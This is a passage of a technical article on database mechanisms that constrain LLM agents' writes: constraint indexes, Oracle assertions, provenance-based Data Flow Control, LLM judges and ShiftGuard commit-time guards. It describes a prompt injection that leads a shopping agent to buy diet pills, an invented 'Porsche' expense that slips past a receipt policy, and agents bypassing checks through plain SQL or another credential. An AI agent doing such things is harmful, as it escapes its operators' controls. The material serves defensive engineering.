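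Some of the speed also comes from keeping the index in memory without logging it to disk. In one comparison, a constraint index handled 1.22 times as many inserts as PostgreSQL's UNIQUE constraint, whose index survives a restart. The results come from the designers' own tests of a proof of concept, which used short transactions. PostgreSQL's documentation advises against holding a transaction open while waiting for user input, because other transactions may wait indefinitely for its locks. An agent that reserves an ID and then spends ten seconds on another model call before committing would cause the same problem.

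### Writers that skip the functions

Kalumin and Deshpande want constraints enforced inside the database because some agents send SQL directly to it. However, their prototype assumes that every writer calls its functions in the same transaction as the update. It does not intercept or prevent plain SQL that skips these functions, and PostgreSQL's advisory locks do not stop such a write either.

A single write that skips the functions makes the check unreliable for every other writer. If an agent adds student 31 with a plain INSERT, the row goes into the table but the constraint index gets no entry for it. Another writer who does call the functions can then create an instructor with the same ID. The duplicate may also make the index rebuild fail at the next restart. A plain DELETE leaves the deleted person's ID in the index, so the check will reject that ID for the next person who should have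 it.

Kalumin and Deshpande present the prototype only as a proof of concept for the enforcement mechanism. In the full architecture they sketch, writers continue to send ordinary updates, and generated operations on the write path maintain the indexes. Middleware that handled every write could in principle also make the necessary calls. Either arrangement might provide complete mediation, but the results don't show that constraint indexes work for agents. None of the six configurations combined constraint indexes with interception, so the overhead of combining them is unknown.

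A designer could partly achieve this today by removing the agent's permission to write to the tables and letting it call only functions that reserve the values and update the row together. The agent could then no longer write whatever SQL a task needs. The restriction would also apply only to the account the agent is supposed to use, and the PocketOS agent found a different credential.

Two other gaps matter for generated SQL. Kalumin and Deshpande wrote the structures for each constraint by hand from templates, and the compiler that would produce them from a declaration does not exist yet. They also do not claim that the undo record works with savepoints, which let a transaction undo part of its work and continue. PostgreSQL uses the same mechanism when a procedure catches an error. If an agent's code reserved an ID, caught an error and carried on, PostgreSQL could undo the row insert but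 leave the reservation in place.

### Oracle's assertions

Oracle's CREATE ASSERTION is further along in this respect. A designer declares the condition, and the database checks it after any statement that could break it, including plain SQL from an agent. For two tables, unique email addresses might look like this:

```sql
CREATE ASSERTION email_unique_across_tables CHECK (
  NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 'shared email'
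    FROM student s, instructor i
    WHERE s.email = i.email));
```

A schema with three tables would need one such assertion for each pair, plus an ordinary UNIQUE constraint on each table.

The check is incremental, as Wildish described. Oracle copies the changed rows into a temporary table and queries the stored data only if those rows could violate the assertion. The work grows with the number of times a table appears in an assertion. In Oracle's example, a student may not have overlapping enrolments in a class and must have completed any prerequisite. Adding one enrolment triggers three validation queries, because the enrolment table appears twice in the rule on overlaps. *Maintaining Data Integrity in Database Applications*, Oracle's guide for developers, recommends ordinary constraints wherever they suffice because they are faster.

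Assertions also handle concurrent writers. In *The Doctor's On-Call Shift solved with SQL Assertions*, Pachot tested two doctors going off call concurrently. Bob's update went through, while Alice's waited until Bob committed and then failed with an error naming the assertion. Pachot traced the wait to a lock on a hash of the assertion and the shift number, so changes to other shifts should rarely wait. This is much like the constraint index's lock on an ID.

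Besides aggregates, an assertion cannot use views, outer joins, UNION, stored functions or the current date, according to Oracle's reference, and it can nest EXISTS conditions at most three deep. The database validates assertions only at the Read Committed isolation level. Assertions also cannot use the standard JOIN keyword. Pachot found in *SQL Assertions, ANSI join, and ORA-08697* that using it produced a misleading error about tables owned by the system. The same condition worked when he listed the tables with commas, as above.

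Oracle addresses one of Tom Lane's objections to assertions in PostgreSQL by requiring a separate privilege to create an assertion that blocks updates to another schema's table. Permission to read the table is not enough. A user who can create assertions in a schema can also alter and drop them there, so an agent with that privilege could remove an assertion that blocked its writes.

### When an exact check blocks legitimate writes

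An exact check rejects an update U only if the resulting data D^U would violate Γ. If Γ is correct, every legitimate update leaves the data satisfying Γ, so the check never rejects a legitimate update. A transaction may have to wait for a lock or retry after a deadlock, but it can still commit. The absence of false rejections is a strong reason to put a constraint in the database if it can be stated exactly.

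The argument depends on Γ being correct. The rule that IDs and emails be unique across the three tables assumes that nobody is both a student and an instructor. A doctoral student who starts teaching breaks that assumption. The database will refuse to add her as an instructor under her existing ID, so the agent may invent a second one, which would satisfy the constraint but make the data wrong. Similarly, if the advisor cap is outdated, the agent might leave a student's real advisor out of the database.

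A correct constraint can also block legitimate work if the database checks it too early. For example, Oracle's rule that every department have an employee would block a new department if checked before the agent adds its first employee. Deferring the check until commit helps only if the agent adds both in the same transaction.

Existing data provide a partial test of whether a constraint is right. By default, Oracle checks all current rows when a designer creates an assertion and refuses to create it if any row violates the condition. Many violations may mean that the data are bad or that the rule is wrong. A designer can skip this test with the NOVALIDATE option or switch the assertion off with DISABLE. Neither option provides the trial mode that Kalumin and Deshpande want for uncertain constraints, in which the database would let a violating write through and record it.

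## Constraints on where a value comes from: Data Flow Control and the tax agent

Some constraints concern a row's derivation, meaning the records it came from and what the query did to them. For example, a rule may require a student's credits to come from the registrar's transcript, which a guard cannot check from the stored row alone. *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) presents a way to state such constraints and enforce them on SQL queries. The work comes from Columbia University's DAPLab, which explained it in a June 2026 blog post using the example of a tax agent.

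### Why ordinary constraints fall short

The agent prepares deductions for a self-employed American. It starts with a full Receipts table and an empty Expenses table. For each receipt, it adds an expense whose `biz_use` column gives the percentage that counts as a business expense. The agent must derive every expense from a real receipt and follow US tax law, which lets a taxpayer deduct at most half the cost of a meal.

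Access control, which determines who may read or write which data, does not help because the agent has to read the receipt for a steak dinner, part of which is deductible, and its job is to write to Expenses. A CHECK constraint on Expenses does not help either, because the category "Meal" is stored in Receipts.

Summers concludes that existing database mechanisms cannot guarantee either rule, which is a little too strong for the meal rule. If each expense carries the ID of its receipt, an Oracle assertion could join the two tables and forbid any expense above 50% whose receipt is for a meal. A foreign key could require that the receipt exist. But neither would detect an agent that typed in an expense from memory with a valid ID, or trace an expense that adds up several receipts and so has no single ID. Both also apply only to stored rows. A third rule in the example requires any public report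 to combine receipts from at least two users, and they could not enforce it if the agent never stored the report in a table.

### Tracing a row to its sources

In database research, the provenance of an output row consists of the input rows that contributed to its existence or value. Researchers often write provenance as a polynomial, multiplying rows that the query joined and adding rows that it summed or could have used as alternatives. For example, if a query joins client c to her two receipts, r₁ and r₂, and totals the costs, the provenance of the total is c·r₁ + c·r₂.

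The database's optimizer, which chooses how to execute a query, might instead add up the receipts first and then join the total to the client. The answer is the same, but the provenance is now c·(r₁ + r₂). If a policy counted symbols, the count would be four for the first version and three for the second, so the same query could pass or fail depending on the optimizer's plan. Summers avoids this by multiplying out the brackets and testing each policy on the resulting list of products, called monomials. The list is c·r₁ and c·r₂ under either plan.

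### Two policies and three receipts

Summers calls the policy language PGN, for Provenance Guard Notation. With short aliases for the two tables, the meal rule looks like this:

```
SOURCE Receipts AS r
SINK Expenses AS e
CONSTRAINT r.cat != 'Meal' OR e.biz_use <= 50%
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

SOURCE names the table that the data come from, and SINK names the table that the query changes. This policy applies to any query that reads Receipts and inserts into or updates Expenses. CONSTRAINT is a condition on each new row and the source rows that contributed to it. ON FAIL sets the action taken when a row violates that condition. REMOVE drops the offending row and keeps the others, while KILL aborts the whole query. Whoever writes the policy can also supply a function that repairs the row or sends the violation to a dashboard. An optional DIMENSION clause brings in other tables, such as a list of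 users and their roles.

The second policy covers invented expenses:

```
SOURCE REQUIRED Receipts AS r
SINK Expenses AS e
CONSTRAINT r.id = e.id
ON FAIL KILL
```

The word REQUIRED extends this policy to every query that writes to Expenses, even if the query never reads Receipts. Such a query fails because no receipt contributed to the new row.

Suppose the agent has three receipts and runs one query that reads them all, estimates `biz_use` for each and inserts the results:

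| Receipt | Category | Cost | Proposed `biz_use` | Meal policy | Receipt policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, printer | Equipment | $200 | 100% | Passes, not a meal | Passes, IDs match | Inserted |
| 2, train ticket | Travel | $80 | 100% | Passes, not a meal | Passes, IDs match | Inserted |
| 3, steak dinner | Meal | $120 | 80% | Fails, 80% is above 50% | Passes, IDs match | Removed |

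Each expense has a single monomial, its own receipt. The agent receives a warning about the dinner. The law allows a $60 deduction for the dinner, which the taxpayer loses unless the agent tries again with 50%.

Next, the agent invents a purchase:

```sql
INSERT INTO Expenses VALUES (4, 'Porsche', 90000, 100);
```

The meal policy does not apply because the query reads no receipts, but the receipt policy aborts the query. The receipt policy would also abort an insert of `(2, 'Train ticket', 80, 100)`, even though that row is identical to one it has just accepted. When a query breaks both policies, KILL takes precedence over REMOVE, so the database inserts nothing.

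The receipt policy is weaker than it looks, however. The agent could write this instead:

```sql
INSERT INTO Expenses
SELECT id, 'Porsche', 90000, 100 FROM Receipts WHERE id = 1;
```

The new row derives from the printer's receipt and has the right ID, so both policies accept it. To reject it, a policy would also have to constrain the item and the cost. PGN can express this, and Summers mentions a rule that the cost may not grow by more than 20% between receipt and expense. Neither policy stops the agent from claiming the same receipt twice, but an ordinary UNIQUE constraint on the expense's ID would.

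The meal policy might also block correct rows. DAPLab describes `biz_use` as the degree to which an expense is business related. A dinner with a client may be entirely business related, in which case the correct value is 100% and the halving belongs in a later step of the tax calculation. The policy would then remove a correct row because whoever wrote the policy had confused the business share with the deductible share.

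### How Passant runs the check inside the query

The obvious way to enforce a policy is to have the database record the provenance of every output row and then test it. But few databases can record provenance, and doing so slows a query by anywhere from 20% to a factor of 10,000, according to Summers. Passant, the enforcement program, instead rewrites each query so that the database performs the check while it computes the result. For the three receipts, the rewritten query might look like this:

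```sql
INSERT INTO Expenses (id, item, cost, biz_use)
SELECT id, item, cost, biz_use
FROM (SELECT id, item, cost, cat,
             predict_biz_use(item, cost) AS biz_use
      FROM Receipts) AS q
WHERE cat <> 'Meal' OR biz_use <= 50;
```

The inner query keeps the category only until the last line tests it. The test prevents the dinner from reaching Expenses without storing any provenance.

Queries that combine rows need slightly more. Suppose the agent reports total spending by category, and the privacy rule requires each total to draw on at least two users. Passant can add a count to the grouping that the query already performs:

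```sql
SELECT cat, SUM(cost)
FROM Receipts
GROUP BY cat
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT uid) > 1;
```

In a query with several joins and groupings, Passant carries such counts from one step to the next. This works for counts, sums, maxima and other quantities that a database can compute from partial results. For other quantities, Passant makes a second pass over the source table, which is usually slower.

Summers measured the overhead on TPC-H, a standard set of analytical queries, using five database engines (DuckDB, Umbra, PostgreSQL, DataFusion and SQL Server). Summers chose a test policy that was always satisfied, because a policy that removes rows can make a query faster. On average, the rewritten queries ran slightly faster than the originals. On DuckDB with a larger dataset, the overhead stayed below 10% for every query except one that used EXISTS, which Passant has to turn into a full join.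 In DAPLab's example, a query took 100 milliseconds without the policy and 100.11 with it. Methods that recorded provenance first were often several times slower, and the worst slowdown was 75,000%.

These numbers come from the system's own developers, and TPC-H queries only read data. The one experiment with writes used 1,000 small updates that moved items from one state to another. Passant blocked every forbidden move and allowed every permitted one. Its overhead was noticeable in this experiment because the updates themselves took so little time.

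Passant also handles only monotonic queries, in which adding input rows can never remove an output row. This excludes a common request, "Add every receipt that isn't in Expenses yet", which needs a non-monotonic construct such as NOT EXISTS. A guard that had to be certain would have to refuse it.

Although Summers wants the database to enforce the policies, Passant runs outside it. This makes Passant portable, but it provides complete mediation only if the agent has no other connection to the database.

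### A test of LLM judges

Many developers would try a simpler approach and ask a second model whether each query complies with the rule. DAPLab tested this on the meal rule with two models, GPT 5.5 and a version of Claude Opus, at several levels of reasoning effort. The judging model received a description of the policy, the query and its results. Each setting used ten queries that inserted expenses for ten synthetic receipts. Five complied with the rule and five broke it.

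No setting scored above 50%, and each judgment took seconds. GPT 5.5 did better than Opus, but only by rejecting every query. Since half of the queries broke the rule, this gets five out of ten right, the same as a coin toss would on average. Such a judge would be useless in practice, which accuracy on a balanced test doesn't show. If one query in a hundred broke the rule, the judge would be right 1% of the time and would block all 99 legitimate queries.

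Ten queries are too few to measure a judge's accuracy precisely. A judge that was right 70% of the time would get five or fewer right in about 15% of such tests. Poor scores in several settings are better evidence than a poor score in one, but all the settings used the same data and a single rule.

A bigger problem, which DAPLab itself notes, is that a judge cannot see the query's data flow and so lacks the information it needs. If the results listed expenses without each receipt's category, the judge would have had to guess which ones were meals, and rejecting everything might have been sensible. The test therefore seems to show that a judge cannot check a derivation it cannot see, but it does not show that models are bad at applying the rule.

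The experiment with 1,000 updates supports this reading. Summers also gave those updates to GPT-5.2, with a description of the permitted moves, and it classified every one correctly. About 30% of them were forbidden, so a model that always gave the same answer would have scored at most about 70%. Passant's advantage in that test was that it ran about 100 times faster. A model may well apply a simple rule accurately when it has the relevant facts, though one perfect score doesn't guarantee that it always will.

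### Do such policies help agents finish their tasks?

A guard that blocks a bad write may leave the agent stuck. In *Environment Steering* (September 2026), Summers, Raghunath and colleagues extended Data Flow Control to general tool calls and measured both safety and completed work. They represented the user's request and each tool's inputs and outputs as database tables. When an agent tries to call a tool, the system treats the call as an insert into that tool's input table and checks the policies before running it.

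In one example, a user asks an agent to reorder a shirt, and an email that the agent reads during checkout contains an instruction to buy diet pills as well. This is a prompt injection, an instruction planted in data for the agent to follow. The call to buy the pills is well formed, but a policy can reject it because the product ID came from the email and not from the user's order history.

The study also added a failure action called RETRY. It blocks the call and returns the failed constraint, an explanation and the tables the arguments should come from. The agent then has to write its new arguments as a SQL query over those tables so that the system can trace the arguments.

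Summers and colleagues tested five open-weight models on four benchmarks. This table gives the average change from having no defense, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Change in task success | Change in attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (office work) | 560 | +12.7 | −23.7 |
| AgentDyn (shopping, GitHub, daily life) | 560 | +6.5 | −40.9 |
| AgentLeak (private records) | 2,000 | Not measured | −66.9 |
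| WildClawBench (safety tasks) | 10 | +8 | −25 |

They also compared their system with nine other defenses on AgentDyn, using the model Qwen3 235B. Their system completed 61% of the tasks, and no attack succeeded. The other defenses either let through nearly as many attacks as no defense or stopped most attacks but completed far fewer tasks.

The most useful experiment kept the policies and model the same and varied only what the guard did after a violation. Attack success fell to about zero in every version. Task success fell by 36.2 points when the guard ended the run at the first violation, and by 10.5 points when it let the agent continue after a generic message ("You have violated a security policy."). With the specific message, task success rose by 6.5 points. Most of the lost work therefore came from how the guard responded to a violation, and much less came from the checks themselves.

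Some of the gain may come from hints that an ordinary constraint would not provide. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model than the one under test, wrote policies for each task from the user's request, and its messages often included the next steps. One message, for an agent asked to buy a smart watch, forbids sending email and then tells the agent to search for a watch, add it to the cart and check out.

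The AgentDyn tasks also contain planted instructions, so a higher success rate partly means that fewer attacks distracted the agent, and it does not measure benign utility. On AgentDojo, Kimi K2.5 was already close to perfect without the policies, and it completed fewer tasks with them because some were too strict. Summers and colleagues acknowledge that their generated policies may be too strict in some places and too loose in others, but they do not report how often the system blocked a legitimate call.

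"Derivation" also has a looser meaning in this study than in a SQL query, because nobody can trace a value through a language model. For free text, such as a web page with a bill on it, the policies test whether the value appears in what the agent read. An account number that an attacker planted on the same page would also pass this test, so the system uses another model to check for planted instructions.

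### Constraints whose test needs a model

Some conditions on derivation have no exact test. In the tax example, users may have typed the receipt categories themselves, entering "lunch w/ client" or "Dinner (Chicago)" instead of "Meal". PGN lets a constraint call a model, which is used only to classify whether a category describes a meal. The database still determines which receipt led to which expense and applies the policy to every query. If the model doesn't classify "lunch w/ client" as a meal, the policy allows the full deduction.

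Summers also describes a way to take the model out of the write path. US law prohibits the use of attributes such as race in credit decisions, but a column called `zip_cluster` may reveal race without naming it. A model can periodically review the schema and record suspicious columns in a table. The policy then uses ordinary SQL to check each query against that list. The model can still be wrong, but a person can review the list before the policy uses it to block queries, and the same query always gets the same result until someone changes the list.

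Lee, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Integrity Constraints*, treat model-based checks as a general extension of integrity constraints. They consider databases that call a language model inside a query, for example to extract lab results from a patient's record or summarize the medical history. Their constraints apply to the output of these calls, whether or not anyone stores it. Some are conventional, such as a required date format. Others require that a summary exclude certain topics, that the model's reasoning be sound, or that the output be relevant to the instruction.

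Their grounding constraints are the closest to the receipt policy. If the model's task is to extract text, the database can check exactly whether the output occurs in the source. If the task is to summarize, another model has to check whether the summary is consistent with the source. Both checks compare content, whereas Data Flow Control checks which rows the query used. Even the exact check can accept a wrong value. If a receipt contains a subtotal of $80 and a total of $95, either number would pass.

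When a check fails, the database can repeat the step a set number of times. If the output still fails, the query can continue with the bad value, leave out the affected rows or abort. These options resemble PGN's, except that continuing lets a known violation through.

Lee and colleagues propose measuring each check by its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, and its recall, the share of violations it catches. An exact check scores 100% on both. The scores of a model-based check depend on the model, the data and the earlier steps of the query, so a check that worked well on last year's records may do worse on this year's. Measuring them usually requires hand-labeled examples. The paper sets out a vision and reports no experiments, so it does not show how reliable such checks would be.

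### Flows across several turns

Agents rarely do everything in one query. A tax agent might first copy the receipts into a working table, tidy up the item names and then insert the results into Expenses:

```sql
CREATE TABLE scratch AS SELECT id, item, cost FROM Receipts;

INSERT INTO Expenses SELECT id, item, cost, 80 FROM scratch;
```

Passant checks each query separately. The second query reads `scratch` but not Receipts, so the meal policy does not apply to it. If that were the only policy, the steak dinner would wrongly get through at 80%. The receipt policy does apply and aborts the query, which wrongly blocks the printer and the train ticket. An agent that reads the receipts in one tool call and types the values into an INSERT in the next has the same problem, and agents probably work this way even more often.

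DAPLab lists the working-table case as one of its next research steps. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025), an earlier paper on the same project, explains part of the difficulty. A series of queries can violate a policy even if no single query does, so the guard has to work out when a violation is final. This is easy for some constraints. If every contributing value must be above 10, a single 8 breaks the rule, whatever the agent reads later. A rule that a statistic must draw on at least three people is harder, because an intermediate result based on two may become acceptable once the agent adds more data.

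Flows that leave the database are even harder, because an email service or a web browser would have to report which inputs led to which outputs, and operating systems, networks and databases all represent data flow differently. *Environment Steering* addresses part of this problem by keeping a history of the agent's tool calls, but it leaves longer chains of steps and flows inside the tools to future work.

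## Safety conditions checked at the moment of commit: the ShiftGuard experiments

An agent can take a value from the right source and still act on it too late. The rows it read may change before it writes, while the model works out the next step and possibly waits for a person to approve it. Refusing the write whenever anything has changed would be safe, but it would also block legitimate work, because most changes in a busy database have nothing to do with the agent's task. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measures how much legitimate work such refusals block. It also tests a guard, part of a system called ShiftGuard, that checks only the facts that make the write safe.

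### Three changes to one snapshot

In one ShiftGuard example, an agent promotes a snapshot, which means making a saved copy of a dataset the one that other systems use. The agent reads that the snapshot has passed validation, that nobody has promoted it yet, and that policy allows the promotion. The snapshot's row also has a version number, currently 1, which goes up whenever someone changes the row. Promotion is safe as long as the three facts still hold and the data are intact.

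Before the agent writes, another process makes one of three changes:

| Change | Row version | Still safe to promote? | Epoch guard | Version guard | Predicate guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new validation result says FAILED | Rises to 2 | No | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit counter in the row goes up | Rises to 2 | Yes | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A note outside the row records that an earlier operation was not applied | Stays at 1 | Yes | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

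The first change creates a dangerous race, because the agent would promote a bad snapshot. The other two races are harmless.

The epoch guard uses one counter for the whole system, the epoch, and blocks if anything at all has changed since the agent's read. The version guard blocks if the row that the agent read has changed. The predicate guard ignores both counters and tests the safety conditions again. Each guard can be a single conditional update, as in these simplified versions:

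```sql
-- Epoch guard: the epoch was 40 when the agent read
UPDATE dataset_snapshot SET promoted = true
WHERE id = 12
  AND (SELECT epoch FROM change_counter) = 40;

-- Version guard: the row's version was 1 when the agent read
UPDATE dataset_snapshot SET promoted = true, version = version + 1
WHERE id = 12
  AND version = 1;

-- Predicate guard
UPDATE dataset_snapshot SET promoted = true
WHERE id = 12
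  AND validation = 'PASSED'
  AND promoted = false
  AND policy = 'ALLOWED'
  AND integrity = 'OK';
```

The check has to be in the same statement as the write. If the agent's software ran a SELECT first and the UPDATE afterward, another change could commit between them. With a single statement, even the default isolation level is enough to protect conditions on the row itself. According to the PostgreSQL manual, an UPDATE that has waited for another writer rechecks its WHERE clause against the new version of the row. So if the failed validation commits first, the predicate guard's update matches no rows, and the tool has to report that as a refusal.

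The version guard, the most familiar of the three, is what programmers call optimistic concurrency control. Many web services offer it through entity tags, which identify the version of a resource that the caller last read. It works without information about what the agent is doing, whereas the predicate guard requires someone to write down the safety conditions of every operation.

### The experiments

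Zheng and colleagues chose 16 operations from four kinds of infrastructure: job schedulers, data pipelines, storage and access control. They include restarting a failed job, deleting a file that nothing refers to, and granting an approved role. Each operation ran either with no fault or with one of five:

- The agent read old data.
- An earlier change was slow to become visible.
- An earlier write succeeded, but its reply timed out.
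- An earlier operation was only partly complete.
- Someone changed the data or the policy at the same time.

Every fault came in a dangerous and a harmless version, so a guard could not succeed simply by blocking whenever it detected a fault.

Three small models (Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B) read each situation and proposed a write. With four instances of each operation and three runs per model, they produced 3,456 proposals. Zheng and colleagues saved these proposals and replayed each one through every guard on a live PostgreSQL database, so any difference in the results came from the guards and not from variation in the models' output. A separate program checked the outcomes without a language model, using its own table of when each operation may take effect.

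Without a guard, 41.7% of the writes by Qwen and Gemma were unsafe. Both models always went ahead, so this rate equals the share of dangerous situations in the test (480 of 1,152 per model) and is not an estimate of how often such races happen in real systems. Phi declined to act on 14.8% of its proposals, which reduced its unsafe rate to 34.6%.

In an earlier, simulated version of the test, a prompt that warned about stale data and concurrent changes made no difference to Qwen or Gemma. It lowered Phi's unsafe rate to 30.1%, but Phi also completed less legitimate work. The models' stated confidence was hardly better than chance at predicting which writes were safe, and Phi's was worse.

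Larger models might be better at noticing warning signs, but they cannot react to a change made after their last turn. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studied agents that fixed bugs and then published the code. In twelve cases involving GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, someone had revoked the permission to publish to production. A check on the resource alone let all twelve writes through. In another test, using the agent framework LangChain, a guard refused 28 unauthorized writes that would otherwise have gone through. The model could not have stopped these writes because it had no turn between the change and the write.

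### What each guard blocked

A second experiment forced the races by having another writer change the data between the agent's read and its write, at the point where an unprotected check is most vulnerable. It tested each method on 1,600 dangerous races, 1,600 harmless ones and 320 attempts with no change to the data.

| Method | Unsafe writes in dangerous races | Wrongful blocks in harmless races | Safe completion overall |
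|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Separate check just before the write | 100% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Epoch guard | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version guard, number held by the runtime | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Predicate guard | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

All three guards stopped every dangerous write, so the choice between them depends on how much legitimate work they let through. The epoch guard was so strict that agents completed less work with it than with no guard.

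Safe completion is a generous measure because it also counts cases in which the other writer produced a valid outcome, such as when another worker had already done what the agent was about to do. This happened in 43.8% of the dangerous races, and the guards got credit for it even though they had blocked the agent. When only the agent's own successful writes are counted, the figures fall to 9.1% for the epoch guard, 18.2% for the version guard and 54.5% for the predicate guard, but the order stays the same.

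### How much follows from the definitions

The predicate guard's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Zheng and colleagues call a race harmless if the declared safety conditions still hold after the change, and the guard allows a write if those same conditions hold. It therefore cannot block a harmless race unless the code has a bug.

The other two block rates also follow from the design. The epoch guard blocks after any change, and every harmless race involves a change, so it blocks 100% of them. The version guard blocks after any change to the row, which occurred in 1,280 of the 1,600 harmless races, so it blocks 80%. If most harmless changes in a real system affect other rows, the version guard will block far fewer legitimate writes. The rates also depend on the denominator. As a share of Qwen's and Gemma's frozen proposals, the epoch guard wrongly blocked 41.7% and the version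 guard 33.3%.

The separate checker is independent code, so it can catch a faulty guard, but the circularity remains because the checker's table gives much the same conditions for each operation as the guard's. For snapshot promotion, both require that validation has passed and that the snapshot is not yet promoted. If a data team decided to accept a snapshot despite a known validation failure, the predicate guard would block a legitimate promotion, and the experiment would count it as a dangerous write correctly stopped. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a different set of conditions would change how some races are labeled.

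The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the version guard. A program that fails a version check normally rereads the row and retries, so a harmless race only delays it briefly. In the forced races, blocked writes stayed blocked, including the harmless ones that the version guard refused. The 80% is therefore a rate of refusals on the first attempt, and is a poor measure of how much work would be permanently lost.

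The experiment shows that a condition inside the UPDATE holds in PostgreSQL under concurrent changes, and that a separate check does not. The results on version numbers, timing, omitted conditions and retries are more informative because they follow less directly from the definitions.

### Who supplies the version number

A version guard compares the row's current version number with the one the agent read, so the earlier number has to be kept until the check. The runtime, the software that carries out the agent's tool calls, can record it when the agent reads the row. Alternatively, the tool can require the model to supply it as an argument, which is easier to build because the runtime does not have to match each write to an earlier read.

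In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, 4.9% of the frozen proposals led to unsafe writes when the model had to supply the row's version number, and none did when the runtime kept track of it. Phi-4-mini produced all of the unsafe writes, at a rate of 14.7%, while Qwen and Gemma produced none. An unsafe write can happen when the agent reads version 1 of a row but the model writes 2 in its tool call. If a failed validation has meanwhile raised the row to version 2, the numbers match and the guard allows the promotion.

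The average depends heavily on which models are tested. In a new set of proposals from six models, the unsafe rate was 31.7% for Llama-3.2-3B, 17.0% for Phi-4-mini, about 1% for both Gemma4-8B and Qwen3.5-27B, and 0.1% for Gemma4-31B. Larger models seem to copy the number more reliably, but even the best of the six occasionally made mistakes. A wrong number can also block a write when nothing has changed, which may be why the models that leaked nothing in the first set still completed less work than they did with the runtime's number.

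The fix takes little work. The runtime already has the number, so it doesn't need to pass it through a model that might change it.

### Serializable transactions and row locks

Databases had ways to handle such races long before LLM agents existed. One is to reread the conditions and write in a single Serializable transaction. In the replay of the frozen proposals, this let no unsafe writes through, blocked no legitimate ones and completed as much work as the predicate guard. Another is to lock the row with SELECT ... FOR UPDATE, check the conditions and then write. In the forced races, this also let no unsafe writes through, and its safe completion rate was 89.8%, compared with 74.4% for the predicate guard.

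The row lock did better because it blocked none of the agent's writes, even in the dangerous races. Apparently it made the other writer wait until the agent had finished, so the agent acted while the conditions still held. This order of events is valid, but it can still leave the data in a bad state, because the agent may promote a snapshot whose validation fails a moment later. Enforcing a rule that no promoted snapshot may have failed validation would require a separate check on the validation process.

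The row lock and the Serializable transaction were both slightly slower than the predicate guard. In runs with randomly timed changes, the median time was typically about 0.3 milliseconds for the predicate guard, a little over 0.4 for the row lock and about 0.5 for the Serializable transaction. Retries were rare, averaging no more than 0.02 per attempt for Serializable. This overhead is negligible compared with the time a model call takes.

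They would become significant if the transaction stayed open while the model was running, since other writers of the row would have to wait. The practical arrangement is to run the model without holding a lock and then open a short transaction that checks everything again. That transaction does the same job as the predicate guard and needs the same list of conditions.

### Forced and randomly timed races

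In the forced experiment, every dangerous change landed at the worst moment. Zheng and colleagues also tested less contrived conditions, running four agents while 1, 4 or 16 other writers each made 20 changes per second. The agents paused for 0.05 or 0.3 seconds between reading and writing. The results below are for the longer pause, with half of the other writers' changes harmless. Each percentage is out of 400 attempts.

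| Other writers | Unsafe writes with no check | Wrongful blocks, epoch guard | Wrongful blocks, version guard | Safe completion, version guard | Safe completion, predicate guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 97.8% | 4.5% | 92.8% | 97.5% |
| 4 | 15.0% | 84.2% | 13.2% | 73.0% | 86.5% |
| 16 | 38.5% | 57.2% | 29.2% | 31.0% | 57.8% |

The version guard performed much better here than in the forced races, at least when there was little other write activity. With one other writer, it completed nearly as much work as the predicate guard. With the shorter pause, its wrongful blocks stayed at or below 2.5% even with 16 writers. A version guard may be good enough for a table that few people change, and it avoids the need to write conditions. Its wrongful blocks become a problem when many writers make harmless changes to the same rows.

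The epoch guard did badly at every traffic level because a single writer anywhere in the system triggered it. Its wrongful blocks fell as traffic rose only because more of its blocks were justified.

The separate check before the write shows why tests with both forced and random timing are needed. It failed in all 1,600 dangerous races when the other change was forced into the gap between the check and the write. With random timing, it let through roughly one unsafe write in 9,600 attempts because the gap was so short. A developer who tested it only under random load would probably conclude that it was safe. An attacker who could time a change to fall in the gap, or a slow network that lengthened the gap, would make unsafe writes more likely.

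Agents also tend to wait much longer than 0.3 seconds. In the simulated version of the test, one extra turn by one of these small models took 1.6 seconds on average, and a human approval can take hours. With the same traffic, these longer waits would make unchecked writes unsafe more often than in the table, and a version guard would refuse more of the harmless ones.

### When the list of conditions is incomplete

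The predicate guard is only as good as its list of conditions. Zheng and colleagues removed or damaged one part of the list at a time and ran the dangerous races again:

| Defect in the conditions | Dangerous races that got through |
|---|---|
| No check of the resource's status | 81.2% of those with old data |
| No check of the policy | 100% of those with a simultaneous change |
| Policy read from a cache that updates late | 100% of those with a simultaneous change |
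| No check that the operation has already happened | 25% of those with a slow or timed-out earlier write |
| Conditions tested on the wrong row | 81.2% of those with old data, 100% of those with a simultaneous change |
| No check of data integrity | None |

Removing a condition let through the kind of fault it would have caught, except for the integrity check. It was redundant because the check for an operation that had already happened stopped the same writes. Removing both checks let through 25% of the dangerous races with partly completed operations.

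None of the defects caused a wrongful block. This is unsurprising for deleted conditions, since a guard with fewer conditions has fewer grounds for blocking a commit. Zheng and colleagues did not test added conditions that were too strict or out of date, which probably cause most wrongful blocks by predicate guards. Their results therefore cover only the damage from missing conditions.

They also wrote down five hazards that the original conditions did not cover, and fixed this list before they repaired the guard:

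- Someone has promoted a newer snapshot of the same dataset.
- The approval for a role has expired.
- A new job refers to a file that the agent is about to delete.
- The worker quota has run out before the agent scales up a job.
- Another process has started rotating the same credential.

All five got past the predicate guard. It tested every condition on its list correctly, and the list was wrong.

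A coarser guard offers some protection against such oversights. Three of the five hazards changed a field in the row that the agent had read, so a version guard should have blocked them even if nobody had anticipated them. The other two changed a different table, where only the epoch guard would have detected the change. The coarse guards' wrongful blocks thus result partly from covering conditions that nobody has written down. Those blocks may be acceptable for an irreversible operation with poorly understood conditions.

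Adding the missing conditions was not always enough either. A repaired guard for deleting a file might look like this:

```sql
UPDATE artifact SET deleted = true
WHERE id = 9
  AND deleted = false
  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM artifact_reference WHERE artifact_id = 9);
```

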